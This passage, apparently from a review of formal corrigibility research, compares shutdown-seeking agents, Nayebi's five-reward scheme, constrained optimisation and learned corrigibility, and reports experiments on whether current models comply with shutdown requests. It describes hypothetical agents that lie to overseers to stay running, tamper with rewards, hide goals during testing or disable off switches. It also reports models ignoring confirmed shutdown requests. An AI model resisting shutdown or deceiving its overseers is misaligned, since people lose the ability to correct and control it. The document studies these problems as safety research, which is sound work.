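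The proposal does not help much with agents that hide their goals during testing. An agent that wants paperclips could press the shutdown button in every test if it expected people to restart it and release it afterwards. Goldstein and Robinson also concede that an agent might lose its shutdown goal if its desires changed.

They are less worried about subagents. They argue that a shutdown-seeking agent faces the same difficulties as a human designer, and would therefore build shutdown-seeking subagents to avoid unpredictable behaviour. But the agent only needs subagents that don't obstruct its own shutdown. What those subagents do to people afterwards makes no difference to its goal.

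### Comparison with corrigibility

| Demand of Soares and colleagues | Shutdown-seeking agent |
|---|---|
| Tolerate or assist shutdown | Yes, because shutdown is its goal |
| Tolerate changes to itself | It may resist losing its shutdown goal |
| Do not manipulate or deceive | Only if the barriers make manipulation a worse route to shutdown |
| Repair safety measures | It has a reason to repair a shutdown button it can use, and to break the barriers |
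| Keep subagents correctable | Not part of the goal |
| Do not seek shutdown | Given up |
| Otherwise do the task | Only as a way to earn shutdown |

Goldstein and Robinson deliberately drop the ban on seeking shutdown. Utility indifference would avoid manipulation, but they think training an agent to balance its ordinary goals against shutdown as precisely as indifference requires would be much harder. Thorstad also drops the ban, but only with catastrophes in mind, whereas a shutdown-seeking agent wants to shut down even when its work is going well.

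The proposal doesn't cover corrections other than shutdown, such as changing the agent's task. Changing the task might be easy, because an agent that makes paperclips only to earn shutdown has no reason to prefer them to staples. But it would still object if it had nearly finished the paperclips and the change delayed its shutdown.

Like POST, the shutdown goal does not guarantee Carey and Everitt's condition of caution. An agent could poison a reservoir and then shut down when told to, leaving the water poisoned.

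## Ranked reward components with proved bounds

Nayebi's corrigible agent receives five separate rewards, for deferring to people, keeping its off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. Their weights determine which takes priority when they conflict. He proves that, in a single round, the best policy is to ask for approval before acting, and he bounds how often an imperfectly trained agent can fail. The guarantees for longer interactions are much weaker.

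### Why a single reward can fail

Nayebi first proves that no single reward can meet all five formal desiderata of Soares and colleagues across a certain class of environments. The agent maximises a discounted sum, in which a reward t rounds ahead counts γ<sup>t</sup> times as much as one now, for some discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The environments in this class contain

- a shutdown action, after which the agent receives 0 forever;
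- a rewiring action, which replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest ordinary reward;
- catastrophic states, which people consider bad but which the reward scores as positive.

The agent refuses to shut down whenever continuing is worth more than 0. It tampers with its reward if it can, because no other action yields as much. If a large reward lies beyond a catastrophic state, the agent passes through that state to reach it.

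The proof builds each failure into the environment. For example, it gives a shut-down agent no reward, which excludes the compensation that utility indifference provides. Nayebi's five rewards also add up to a single number, and an agent that maximised this number would rewire it too if doing so yielded enough reward. The theorem is therefore a good argument against rewards that ignore shutdown and tampering, but it does not show that a single number can never work.

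### Five rewards and their weights

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues) introduced the setting, an off-switch game with private information. In each round of Nayebi's version, the agent also sends a message, then acts immediately, switches itself off or waits for the human's decision. The last column gives weights for a worked example.

| Reward | Score | Weight |
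|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | α<sub>1</sub> = 7 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch is as likely to work as if the agent had done nothing, and as low as −1 if not | α<sub>2</sub> = 5 |
| Truth | +1 if everything the agent says is true, −1 otherwise | α<sub>3</sub> = 4 |
| Low impact | 0 for no side effects, and as low as −1 for large ones | α<sub>4</sub> = 3 |
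| Task | between −B and B; here B = 1 | α<sub>5</sub> = 1 |

To score impact, the designer chooses several quantities, such as whether the power supply is on. The impact of a move is the average difference between the agent's forecasts of these quantities after the move and its forecasts if it had done nothing. This adapts a method called attainable utility preservation.

The one-round theorem requires three safety margins to be positive:

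- Δ<sub>1</sub> = 2α<sub>1</sub> − 2α<sub>3</sub> − α<sub>4</sub> − 2Bα<sub>5</sub> = 14 − 8 − 3 − 2 = 1
- Δ<sub>2</sub> = 2α<sub>3</sub> − α<sub>4</sub> − 2Bα<sub>5</sub> = 8 − 3 − 2 = 3
- Δ<sub>3</sub> = −c<sub>min</sub>α<sub>4</sub> − 2Bα<sub>5</sub> = 3 − 2 = 1

Here c<sub>min</sub> is an impact score, which the example sets to −1. Each margin compares what the agent gains by behaving well with the most it could lose on lower-ranked rewards. If the agent waits instead of acting, its deference score rises from −7 to 7, a gain of 14. At worst, it loses 8 on truth, 3 on impact and 2 on the task, so waiting is better by at least 1. Similarly, telling the truth is better than lying by at least 3, and avoiding impact is better by at least 1. Nayebi concludes that every optimal policy waits, leaves the switch usable, tells the truth, has no impact, and pursues the task only within those limits.

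### Gaps in the one-round theorem

The theorem assumes obedience. If the agent waits and the human chooses "off", it shuts down under the rules of the game, so the deference reward only has to make the agent wait.

The truth result requires an agent that knows which statements are false. Nayebi's proof replaces each false statement with a true one, which an agent with incomplete information may be unable to do. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that a bridge is safe, and the human will approve a delivery worth 1 only if the agent says the bridge is safe. Making the claim lowers the agent's expected truth score from 4 to 3.2 but gains 1 on the task, so the agent makes it. The claim is false one time in ten, even though all three margins are positive.

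One problem with the impact result is that the proof holds only if c<sub>min</sub> is the mildest impact score other than 0, so setting it to −1 assumes that impact is all or nothing. If the designer tracks three yes-or-no quantities and an action is certain to change one of them, the impact is 1/3 and α<sub>4</sub> has to exceed 6. For an impact of 0.01, α<sub>4</sub> would have to exceed 200. Nayebi suggests rounding every impact up to a multiple of some fixed step, which keeps the weights manageable but exaggerates small effects.

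Second, the proof assumes that the agent can always find a truthful message that leads to no impact. In a comment beneath his summary of the work, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, Nayebi explains that an action the human approves still counts towards the other four rewards. Suppose repairing a road is worth 1 but has an impact of 1, while being shut down has no impact and is worth 0. Approval then gives the agent −3 + 1 = −2, so it prefers to be shut down. It would choose the true statement most likely to make the human refuse, which is the kind of incentive that the third desideratum, S3, forbids.

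The protection the impact reward provides also depends on which quantities the designer tracks. If the designer tracks only whether the switch works and whether the agent's values are unchanged, an agent could propose dismantling a town's water pumps and still get a perfect impact score.

### Two kinds of error

A trained agent will not have exactly the intended rewards or follow the best policy for them. Nayebi separates these errors:

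- **Model error**, ε<sub>model</sub>, is the largest difference, over everything that could happen in a round, between the learned total reward and the intended one.
- **Control error**, ε<sub>ctrl</sub>, is how much expected reward the agent loses by not following the best policy.

With a total error of ε = ε<sub>ctrl</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>, he proves that

P(failure) ≤ ε (1/Δ<sub>1</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>2</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>3</sub>).

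The agent fails if it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an impact. In the example, the probability of failure is at most (1 + 1/3 + 1)ε = 7ε/3, where ε is the total error. A control error of 0.02 and a model error of 0.01 give a total of 0.06, so the bound is 14 per cent. To get the bound below 1 per cent with a perfect planner, the model error would have to be below about 0.001, on a total reward that can range from −20 to 12. Multiplying all the weights by ten wouldn't help, because the same mistakes in the five rewards would then produce ten times as much error.

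The abstract describes the rewards as learned to a small mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. If the learned truth reward scores a single lie as true, the model error is 8 and the bound exceeds 1, which makes it useless. This holds even if that lie would come up only once in a billion rounds.

The factor of 4 is larger than necessary. Nayebi measures control error against the intended reward, so control error already includes any loss from pursuing the wrong reward. A developer who lacks the intended reward can measure control error only against the learned reward, and the same argument then gives ε<sub>ctrl</sub> + 2ε<sub>model</sub>.

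### Benefit depends on the overseer

The five rewards make the agent wait whatever the human does, but they don't guarantee that people benefit, as Nayebi stressed in a talk in January 2026. His proof uses the earlier example, in which the human approves everything and even shutdown is harmful. Changing the values to −2 for acting and 0 for shutdown isolates the effect of vigilance. With the same agent, a human who approves everything then gets −2, while a vigilant one gets 0.

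Nayebi then proves that his agent is beneficial if the human is vigilant and shutdown is not harmful on average. The proof shows that an agent that waits is obedient, assumes Carey and Everitt's other two conditions, and applies their theorem. The design therefore provides obedience but not vigilance or caution. Truthfulness helps an overseer to some extent, but an agent that says nothing also gets the full truth reward.

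The theorem measures both vigilance and benefit by the task reward. Nayebi criticises earlier work for assuming an explicit measure of human utility, but his own result needs one too. Suppose a chatbot's task reward is conversation time. The bot asks permission to continue and persuades users only with true statements, such as that a friend has just mentioned them online. By this measure, more conversation is always better, so a user who never stops counts as vigilant and the bot counts as beneficial, even if the user regrets all the time spent talking to it.

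With errors, the guarantee depends on g, the expected task utility when the agent does not fail. The total error must be at most

g / ((B + g)(1/Δ<sub>1</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>2</sub> + 1/Δ<sub>3</sub>)).

If g is 0.5 in the example, the limit is 1/7, and an agent at that limit may fail a third of the time. The benefit guarantee can therefore hold for an agent that often breaks the rules. If g is 0, the guarantee allows no error.

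### The cost of always asking

An agent that asks before every action needs an overseer to answer each request. An overseer who wrongly approves 1 per cent of bad requests will probably catch most of them. But if a programming task takes 500 steps and each step carries an independent 1 per cent chance of a lapse that matters, the chance of at least one is more than 99 per cent. The designer can reduce the number of approvals by treating a whole task as one action, but the overseer then cannot stop the agent partway through.

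The agent is not allowed to switch itself off either. In the example, it loses 14 units of deference reward if it does so instead of waiting. An agent that realised at night that its work was causing a gas leak would have to ask permission to stop, and the game does not model an overseer who fails to reply.

However, an agent that asks permission can still use its own knowledge. In the earlier example of a robot with routine and risky jobs, the robot would average 0.7 if it asked about every job without explanation, and 1.1 if it did the routine jobs without asking. Nayebi's messages let the robot say which kind of job it has, so it can ask about every job and still average 1.1.

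### Many rounds

In the longer game, the agent maximises the discounted sum of its total rewards over T rounds. The action that creates a subagent copies the five rewards into it, so subagents are corrigible by assumption. An agent with permission to write and run code might create a subagent without using that action.

Nayebi's proof replaces one bad move with a good one. This gains at least the relevant margin in that round but may change every later round, at a cost of up to

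ε<sub>0</sub> = 2B<sub>max</sub>γ/(1 − γ), where B<sub>max</sub> = α<sub>1</sub> + α<sub>2</sub> + α<sub>3</sub> + α<sub>4</sub> + Bα<sub>5</sub>.

The theorem therefore requires all three margins to exceed ε<sub>0</sub>, which severely limits the discount factor:

1. The impact margin Δ<sub>3</sub> is less than α<sub>4</sub>, because impact scores never fall below −1.
2. B<sub>max</sub> is more than 4α<sub>4</sub>, because the three weights above α<sub>4</sub> are all larger.
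3. So α<sub>4</sub> has to exceed 8α<sub>4</sub>γ/(1 − γ), which means that γ is below 1/9.

Satisfying all three margins at once lowers the limit to 1/11. The example's weights add up to 20 and its smallest margin is 1, so γ must be below 1/41. The paper's first version, from July 2025, puts the limit at 1/3 when c<sub>min</sub> is −1, but this does not account for having to raise the three weights above α<sub>4</sub> when α<sub>4</sub> is raised. Nayebi's February 2026 version has the same definitions and conditions, so the lower limits still apply. He suggests clipping rewards to allow a larger γ, but clipping the task reward cannot help because the limit of 1/11 was already calculated with that reward as negligible.

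The theorem covers only agents that barely plan ahead. With a discount factor γ of 1/11, a reward two rounds away counts for less than 1 per cent of an immediate one, whereas reinforcement learning often uses discount factors around 0.99.

A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* raised the related worry that ranked rewards work only if the agent ignores the distant future and is certain about the near future. Nayebi replied that the four safety rewards are one-step tests, so discounting does not affect them. This reply would hold for an agent that considered each round's safety rewards separately, but the agent in the theorem adds them up over time.

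This can give a patient agent a reason to lie. Suppose an honest report would lead the human to shut the agent down, while one lie would keep it running indefinitely. The agent loses 8 units of truth reward now by lying. If a shut-down agent earns no deference reward, staying on is worth 7 units in every later round, or 7γ/(1 − γ) in total. This total exceeds 8 when γ is above about 0.53, so the agent would then deceive its overseer to keep earning the deference reward. At γ = 0.9, the total is 63. A designer could prevent this by continuing to give the deference reward after shutdown, much as utility indifference compensates an agent.

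A low discount factor creates the opposite problem for the failure bound, which is

P(failure) ≤ ε<sub>γ</sub> × Σ<sub>j</sub> 1/(Δ<sub>j</sub> − ε<sub>0</sub>) × (1 + γ<sup>−1</sup> + … + γ<sup>−(T−1)</sup>),

where ε<sub>γ</sub> = ε<sub>ctrl</sub> + 4ε<sub>model</sub>/(1 − γ). With the example's weights, γ at 1/50 and only five rounds, the bound is about 72 million times ε<sub>γ</sub>. Nayebi's summary describes the failure probability as growing linearly rather than exponentially, which is true of its dependence on error but not on the number of rounds. An agent that hardly values the fifth round loses almost nothing by misbehaving in it, so even a tiny control error permits misbehaviour there. Measuring the control error afresh from each round onwards would remove this growth.

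The guarantee of benefit is weaker still. Its main term is a positive number times (g − B), where g is now the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure. Task utility cannot exceed B, so this term is never positive. The bound can guarantee benefit only if task utility is at its maximum in every round, and even then it allows no error. The 2026 version keeps this condition. The problem arises because the proof allows for the possibility that immediate shutdown is worth as much as B in every round. If shutdown were known to be worth 0, g could replace g − B, and the bound would tolerate small errors.

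Nayebi also represents gradual loss of control by a number between 0 and 1, which rises when the agent takes actions that the designer has marked as risky. He proves that, if the agent does not fail, the chance of this number ever exceeding λ over T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). For 100 rounds and a λ of 0.9, this limit is 99.6 per cent, which rules out very little. The proof also assumes that the agent never raises the number's expected value, but none of the five rewards depends on the number, so the agent could propose a risky action and the human could approve it.

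### Checking an arbitrary agent

These theorems concern an agent that has the five rewards, but somebody might hack it and replace them. Nayebi therefore asks whether an auditor could check an arbitrary agent. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given computer program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case.

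1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility.
2. Take any program, and build an agent that quietly runs it and disables its own off switch if the program stops.
3. This agent violates corrigibility exactly when the program stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Nayebi extends the result to checkers that can consult an oversight method such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. He notes that both results may already have been common knowledge among researchers.

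The theorem shows that no method can correctly determine, for every agent, whether it is safe. People may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, just as they can prove that many particular programs stop. For any agent, simulating every possible course of events for longer and longer periods would eventually reveal a violation if one were possible, but it might never confirm that none was.

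Limiting the check to a fixed number of steps makes the question decidable, because an auditor can in principle try every possible course of events. Nayebi makes the stronger claim that a fast randomised test can decide whether the probability of a violation within that limit is exactly zero. His test runs the agent many times and adds noise to protect privacy, and the agent passes if the estimated violation rate is below a quarter. An agent that disables its off switch in one run in ten would therefore usually pass, even though its probability of a violation is not zero.

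More runs and a stricter threshold would put a tighter limit on how common violations could be, but they could not establish a probability of zero. Suppose an agent misbehaves only if its environment produces a particular random password of 100 binary digits. No feasible number of runs would reveal the misbehavior. A fast test that always detected such cases would also solve a large family of problems, known as NP, that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

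An agent could also wait to commit a violation until after the period a check covers, so Nayebi recommends repeating short checks. If each one covers the next 30 days, starting from the agent's current state, the fourth would cover a violation planned for day 100, provided the simulation resembled the real world closely enough. He adds that a check needs to reveal only whether the agent is safe, which would let a company keep its model secret. In his proof, however, the auditor runs the test alone, so it needs some way to run the agent.

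### Which rewards exist

Nayebi reports no experiments, and nobody has yet trained an agent on the five rewards together. In the first version of the paper, Nayebi calls the framework implementable and suggests how to build each part for a language model. The 2026 version omits those suggestions and states that the results are not a turn-key solution for current models.

| Reward | Suggested signal | Status |
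|---|---|---|
| Deference | the probability that the model produces a token that ends its output | proposed |
| Switch access | an estimate of the model's causal influence on whether shutdown is reachable | proposed |
| Truth | factual accuracy, checked against retrieved documents | related tests exist, such as the TruthfulQA benchmark |
| Low impact | changes in the model's internal representations | proposed |
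| Task | ordinary training on human feedback | in wide use |

Nayebi writes that the truth and impact signals work in conversations of about 4,000 tokens, but gives no measurements. He expects agents that work for hours to need richer data. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, whereas the theorem needs the agent to be truthful about its current situation. The suggested deference signal has a similar problem, since a model that readily ends its output may still have acted without permission before doing so.

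## Whether these properties are easier to state, train and check than alignment

Researchers often recommend corrigibility as a smaller target than human values, because a developer who cannot write down everything people care about might still build a system that stops when told. The formal definitions only partly support this. Obedience is much easier to state and test than alignment with human values, but the definitions of vigilance and caution refer directly to those values. The evidence on training comes mostly from small experiments, none of which compares the two targets on the same model.

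### An algorithm that works by assumption

Carey and Everitt turn their definition directly into an algorithm, which they call constrained optimisation. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest expected task reward, E<sup>π</sup>[R], subject to

P<sup>π</sup>(C = 0) = 1, P<sup>π</sup>(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1 and E<sup>π</sup>[U<sub>S=0</sub>] ≥ 0.

The algorithm's constraints are ensured vigilance, obedience and caution. If at least one policy satisfies all three, the algorithm returns a shutdown-instructable policy. This follows directly from the definition.

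The algorithm can avoid manipulation in the example where both indifference methods chose it. In that example, manipulating the human is worth γ to the agent and running is worth 1. An agent that manipulates and then obeys breaks the vigilance constraint, because some people who would be better off without the agent ask it to continue. The constraints allow honest obedience, which is worth 1/2 on average, so the agent chooses it if γ is below 1/2. If γ is higher, the agent does best by manipulating everyone and then always shutting down, which also satisfies all three constraints.

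To run the algorithm, a designer has to supply the probability of vigilance and the expected utility after shutdown for every policy the agent might follow. Both depend on U, the human's true utility. Carey and Everitt concede that anyone who had U could build an agent that maximised it, which would make instructions unnecessary or much less useful. They also note that a corrigible agent is supposed to help its operators even when its utility function is wrong, so an algorithm that takes U as an input is unsatisfactory.

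An error in U can make the constraints fail. In the example of the agent that dismantled a town's water pumps, the residents' utility was −10 if the agent shut down. If the designers' version of U leaves out the pumps, it might give 0 instead, and the algorithm would then treat the agent as cautious.

*The limits of corrigibility* similarly argues, though informally, that strong corrigibility requires working out human values in all but a few simple cases, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and long-term. It takes little judgement about values to decide whether a chatbot should end a conversation, but a great deal to decide whether a town would be better off without an agent that has run its water supply for ten years.

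### What a single comparison saves

The conditions use less information about U than an agent would need to maximise it, so the circularity is less damaging than it looks. In each situation, vigilance depends only on whether letting the agent run is worse than shutting it down. Caution depends on whether one average is negative. To maximise U, an agent would have to find the best of all its policies.

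Suppose people can estimate a plan's advantage over shutdown to within 30 units, and two plans are really 40 and 60 units better than shutdown. The estimates could be 70 and 30, so an agent that maximised estimated utility could pick the worse plan. The estimates would still correctly show that both plans are better than shutdown.

Vigilance also permits unnecessary requests, so the overseer can use a safety margin. If they ask for shutdown whenever the estimate is below 30, they will catch every plan worse than shutdown but also stop some good ones. The overseer doesn't need a formula for U either, just as a patient can tell a dentist to stop without having a theory of wellbeing.

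Much of this advantage disappears if the agent searches for policies that pass the comparison. Suppose 1,000 policies earn a high task reward, and all of them are 10 units worse for people than shutdown. If a faulty estimate rates one of them as better than shutdown, an agent under constrained optimisation will find and choose that policy. The estimate therefore has to be much more reliable than it would for a plan someone proposed in good faith.

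Nayebi has a different argument for a small target. He cites his earlier result that alignment faces inherent complexity barriers when there are too many objectives, even for agents with unlimited computing power and even if alignment need only be approximate. He concludes that designers should settle on a small set of values, and offers his five rewards as such a set. This is a good reason to prefer few objectives to many, but a single objective, such as "do what is best for people", can still be hard to specify.

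### Defining shutdown

Some of the proposed properties are defined without reference to human values. Obedience concerns whether a request leads to shutdown, POST concerns the length of a trajectory, and a shutdown-seeking agent's only goal is to be shut down. But all of them need a definition of shutdown. Soares and colleagues pointed this out in 2015, and Carey and Everitt wrote in 2023 that the question of how to define shutdown had received only limited attention.

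For a program on a single computer, shutdown can mean that the program has stopped running. For an agent that balances supply and demand on an electricity network, it can mean at least two things. If it means that all the agent's processes have stopped, it is easy to verify, but a sudden stop could black out a city. If it means that human operators have taken over a stable network, it is safer, but the agent stays in control during the handover, and after three weeks it might be either obeying or stalling.

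The designer could set a deadline of six hours, but handing over that quickly might be dangerous during a storm. Somebody then has to decide how much delay a given risk of blackout justifies, which is a judgement about human values. The safer definition of shutdown makes caution easier to satisfy by including that judgement.

Delegation raises a similar problem. Suppose the network agent has hired a firm to repair power lines and given another company's AI model control of several substations. Stopping everything would interrupt the repairs, while stopping only the agent's own processes would leave the other model in control of the substations. A designer could list what must stop, what must pass to a named person and what may continue. The list would not cover systems the agent brought in later, so the agent would have to register each one, and somebody would have to check that it had.

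### Substitutes for caution and vigilance

Carey and Everitt suggest several methods that might approximate caution or vigilance without full knowledge of human values. For caution, designers could encourage actions whose effects are small or reversible. Attainable utility preservation, which Nayebi adapted for his impact reward, does this by penalising changes in what the agent could achieve. A related method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. It would give the water agent a reason to leave the pumps alone if running the supply by hand was one of those tasks.

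However, an action with a small, reversible effect can still violate caution. Anyone can reopen a closed valve, but if the agent shuts down while the valve is closed, a hospital may have no water. Conversely, vaccinating a town has a large, irreversible effect, yet the residents may be better off whether or not the agent shuts down afterward. A designer can give more weight to the hospital's water supply, but that requires some knowledge of what people value. Listing a hundred things that must keep working is still far easier than writing a complete utility function.

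To promote vigilance, Carey and Everitt suggest debates between AI advisers, explanations of the agent's plans, indifference methods that discourage lying, and interpretability tools that detect lying by examining a model's internal workings. They expect some existing methods to fall short because their theorem requires vigilance with probability one. They regard finding out when such methods come close enough as a central task for future work.

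A test of debate for this purpose should report how many of the bad plans the overseer approved, because overall accuracy would be a poor measure of success. Suppose an overseer listens to debates about 1,000 plans, of which 20 are worse than shutdown. An overseer who approves everything is right 98 per cent of the time but misses all 20. One who stops those 20 and 80 good plans is right only 92 per cent of the time but is fully vigilant.

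### Christiano's case that corrigibility is easy to learn

Even if nobody can define corrigibility precisely, a model might learn it from examples. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in a 2017 essay also called *Corrigibility*. He uses the word broadly, to mean that an agent helps people correct its mistakes, stay informed about what it is doing and remain in control.

Christiano argues that an agent with only a rough model of people can predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press its off button and don't want it to lie to them. He also thinks it is easier to judge whether a plan would mislead someone than to devise a deceptive plan, so an agent clever enough to devise one should be able to predict that its overseer would object. He expects such predictions to improve as agents become more capable.

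Christiano also argues that a corrigible agent's mistakes tend to shrink. An agent that has learned a distorted version of human values will usually build successors with the same distortion. But a corrigible agent knows that its overseer would want its understanding to improve, so it prefers successors that share the overseer's actual preferences. He describes this as a broad basin of attraction, in which any agent that starts close enough to the target moves towards it.

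Christiano's argument is informal, and he concedes that some small changes to an agent could still take it out of the basin and that learned corrigibility may fail in unfamiliar situations. He thinks the most plausible remedy is adversarial training, which uses examples chosen to make the agent fail. He is optimistic about agents learning corrigibility, but does not expect anyone to specify it in a way that is both simple and useful in an algorithm.

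Christiano's argument also does not cover every agent that accepts correction. If an agent is corrigible only because accepting correction serves long-term values it shares with its overseer, he expects a slight difference in those values to turn the two into adversaries. He thinks CIRL can fail this way too, if the agent infers values slightly different from those the overseer would endorse on reflection.

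*The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* treats the basin as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, find what is wrong and fix it. Corrigibility matters because agents without it generally have an incentive to interfere with this process. On this reading, progress also depends on the engineers, because an agent that accepts every repair will not improve if nobody can find the fault.

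### Yudkowsky's case that training will not hold

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-author of the 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues, is much more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he calls corrigibility "anti-natural" for an agent that reasons about consequences, because almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid shutdown. He compares training such an agent to accept shutdown to training a system that has mastered arithmetic to answer that 222 + 222 = 555. The system may learn to give this answer in training, but it will probably return to the general rules of arithmetic on new problems. He adds that an agent may think of some arguments against accepting correction only once it is highly intelligent.

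Yet Yudkowsky also considers corrigibility the easier target. He thinks building an AI that wants exactly what humans would want on reflection is far out of reach for a first attempt. He considers corrigibility less unworkable, but still "lethally unworkable". He and Christiano therefore disagree mainly about whether corrigibility is easy enough to achieve.

The arithmetic analogy fits some agents better than others. Thornley's theorems show that agents with certain ordinary preferences will reliably interfere with their shutdown button, so accepting shutdown would be an exception to how they choose. It would not be an exception for a POST agent, or for the kind of agent Christiano describes, which acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it turn off when told.

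Christiano's argument is also incomplete, because being able to predict which plans its overseer would object to doesn't make an agent care about the objections. The agent could use the same ability to hide those plans.

### What an agent does in situations it has not met

Both positions depend on how trained behaviour carries over to new situations. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) about this. They assume that training ensures good behaviour in the situations an agent has met but places no limits on what it has learned about others. Under this assumption, every reward function that fits the training is equally likely.

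Suppose the agent meets a new situation in which it can either shut down or move to a state that it can keep returning to. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any reward function that fits the training and makes shutdown the best choice.
2. Swap the rewards for being shut down and for being in the other state. The new function fits the training equally well, because the agent met neither state in training.
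3. If the agent is patient enough, shutdown is no longer the best choice under the new function.
4. Every function that favours shutdown therefore has an equally likely counterpart that does not, so the agent has at most about an even chance of shutting down.

With nine such states instead of one, each function that favours shutdown has nine counterparts, and the chance falls to about one in ten.

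Thorstad rejects the assumption that all these reward functions are equally likely. An agent that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one, because training teaches it about snakes and theft in general. This is a strong objection for current models, which often handle unfamiliar examples well, but it leaves open which general rule an agent has learned. An agent that always stopped when asked during training might have learned to stop whenever its operator says so, or only when nothing important is unfinished. The two rules could agree on nearly every training example.

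### Evidence from training

Few experiments have trained for corrigibility outside gridworlds. Cullen and colleagues trained language models with DReST, but the models only chose from written lists of options.

Hudson tested the corrigibility transformation on larger language models, but only by describing the transformed goal in a prompt. Hudson expects models to learn the goal more robustly through training, which future experiments could test. For this training, the network would need a second output that predicts how much reward the agent would get if it refused updates. This predictor could steer the agent towards actions whose results are easy to predict. To prevent this, Hudson proposes making two predictors compete, so that neither gains from influencing the agent's choice.

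*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) sets out a plan for training models with corrigibility as their only goal. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in October 2025, Harms argued that other goals give an AI reasons to resist correction, even if its developers add corrigibility as a constraint. Alignment might follow more naturally without those goals. At that time, essentially no benchmarks, training runs or papers had tested the idea in practice.

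OpenAI researchers used reinforcement learning to train beneficial traits into models, and report that the improvements spread to tasks and subjects outside the training, even when they trained on a single subject. The models also became harder to steer towards harmful behaviour through prompts or further training. This is some reason to hope that willingness to accept correction could spread in the same way. But it is just as much a reason to hope that developers can train good values directly, so it does not show that corrigibility is easier to train.

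For a fair comparison, researchers would train two copies of the same model on the same amount of data, one to accept correction and the other to act on a description of human values. They would then measure how often each failed in unfamiliar situations.

### How much a passed test shows

Obedience is easier to check than alignment. An auditor can ask an agent to stop and see whether it does, without access to its internals or having to decide what would be best for anyone. Checking alignment requires people to agree on which of many possible actions was right.

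No finite number of tests can establish that an agent obeys with probability one. If it disobeys with probability p in each trial, the chance that it never does so in n independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. With 300 trials, this chance is 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent, so an auditor who sees no failures can be 95 per cent confident only that p is below about 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to one in a million at the same confidence takes about 3 million trials.

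Biyani and colleagues ran a test of this size, in which Grok 4.6 complied with all 300 shutdown requests in one set of programming tasks. They report a 95 per cent interval of 0 to 0 for the failure rate, because they calculated it by resampling their own results, and resampling data without failures can never produce one. The formula gives an upper limit of 1 per cent. Even this may be too low, because the trials used 50 tasks with six requests each. If failures depended entirely on the task, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the limit would be about 6 per cent.

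Any such limit applies only to situations like those in the test. An agent might behave differently once it is more capable, as Yudkowsky warns, or if it can tell it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues found that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise a test drawn from a real developer's conversation than one drawn from a standard benchmark. Tests drawn from real conversations are therefore probably better evidence about ordinary use.

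### How often current models stop

Biyani and colleagues ran their main trials in October 2026 or shortly before, with agents that could check whether a shutdown request came from their trusted operator. They had also run a smaller set in which the same requests arrived as plain text that the agents could not check. The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model failed to comply. SWE-bench Verified is a set of software bugs to fix, and Terminal-Bench 2 is a set of command-line tasks.

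| Model | SWE-bench, could check | SWE-bench, could not check | Terminal-Bench, could check | Terminal-Bench, could not check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 8.7 | 11.7 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 16.0 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 11.0 | 3.9 | 29.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.7 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 23.0 |

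High rates of ignoring unverified requests do not necessarily show disobedience, because an agent should be suspicious of a message that anyone could have written. Anthropic's Fable 5 ignored 23 per cent of unverified requests to stop on Terminal-Bench, but it stopped for only 1 of 32 fake requests hidden in its task data. When it could check who had sent the request, it almost always complied. Designers can apparently improve obedience a good deal by giving agents a reliable way to identify their operator, although the main trials also reminded agents that they could check, which may explain some of the improvement.

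The clearest failures are those in which an agent confirmed that a request was genuine and still did not comply. They made up 11 per cent of failures on Terminal-Bench, 25 per cent on SWE-bench and 61 per cent on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' conversations. Multiplied by the overall failure rates, these shares come to about 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9 per cent of all trials. SWE-chat therefore had the most failures after confirmation, although Terminal-Bench had the most overall. Some of the failures after confirmation may have been mistakes, since in about a fifth of all SWE-chat failures the agent agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone shutdown.

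Compliance also depended on the wording and timing of the request. On SWE-chat, agents ignored 2.7 per cent of plain instructions to stop but only 0.3 per cent of notices that the task had been cancelled. Qwen ignored 18.2 per cent of the plain instructions. As tasks progressed, DeepSeek's failure rate on SWE-bench rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent, while Qwen's on Terminal-Bench fell from 21.6 to 2.9 per cent. An auditor who used only one type of request, or always sent it at the same point, could easily get a misleading result.

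The earlier experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, also found that wording matters. A simple instruction to comply almost eliminated shutdown avoidance in o3 and GPT-5 but not in Grok 4. The researchers then made the instruction clearer:

| Instruction to Grok 4 | Runs in which it avoided shutdown |
|---|---|
| Comply with shutdown | 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the current task | 67% |
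| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | 2% |

In the follow-up by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, telling the model why it was being shut down worked just as well as telling it how to comply, even though the reason was that a more capable system would replace it.

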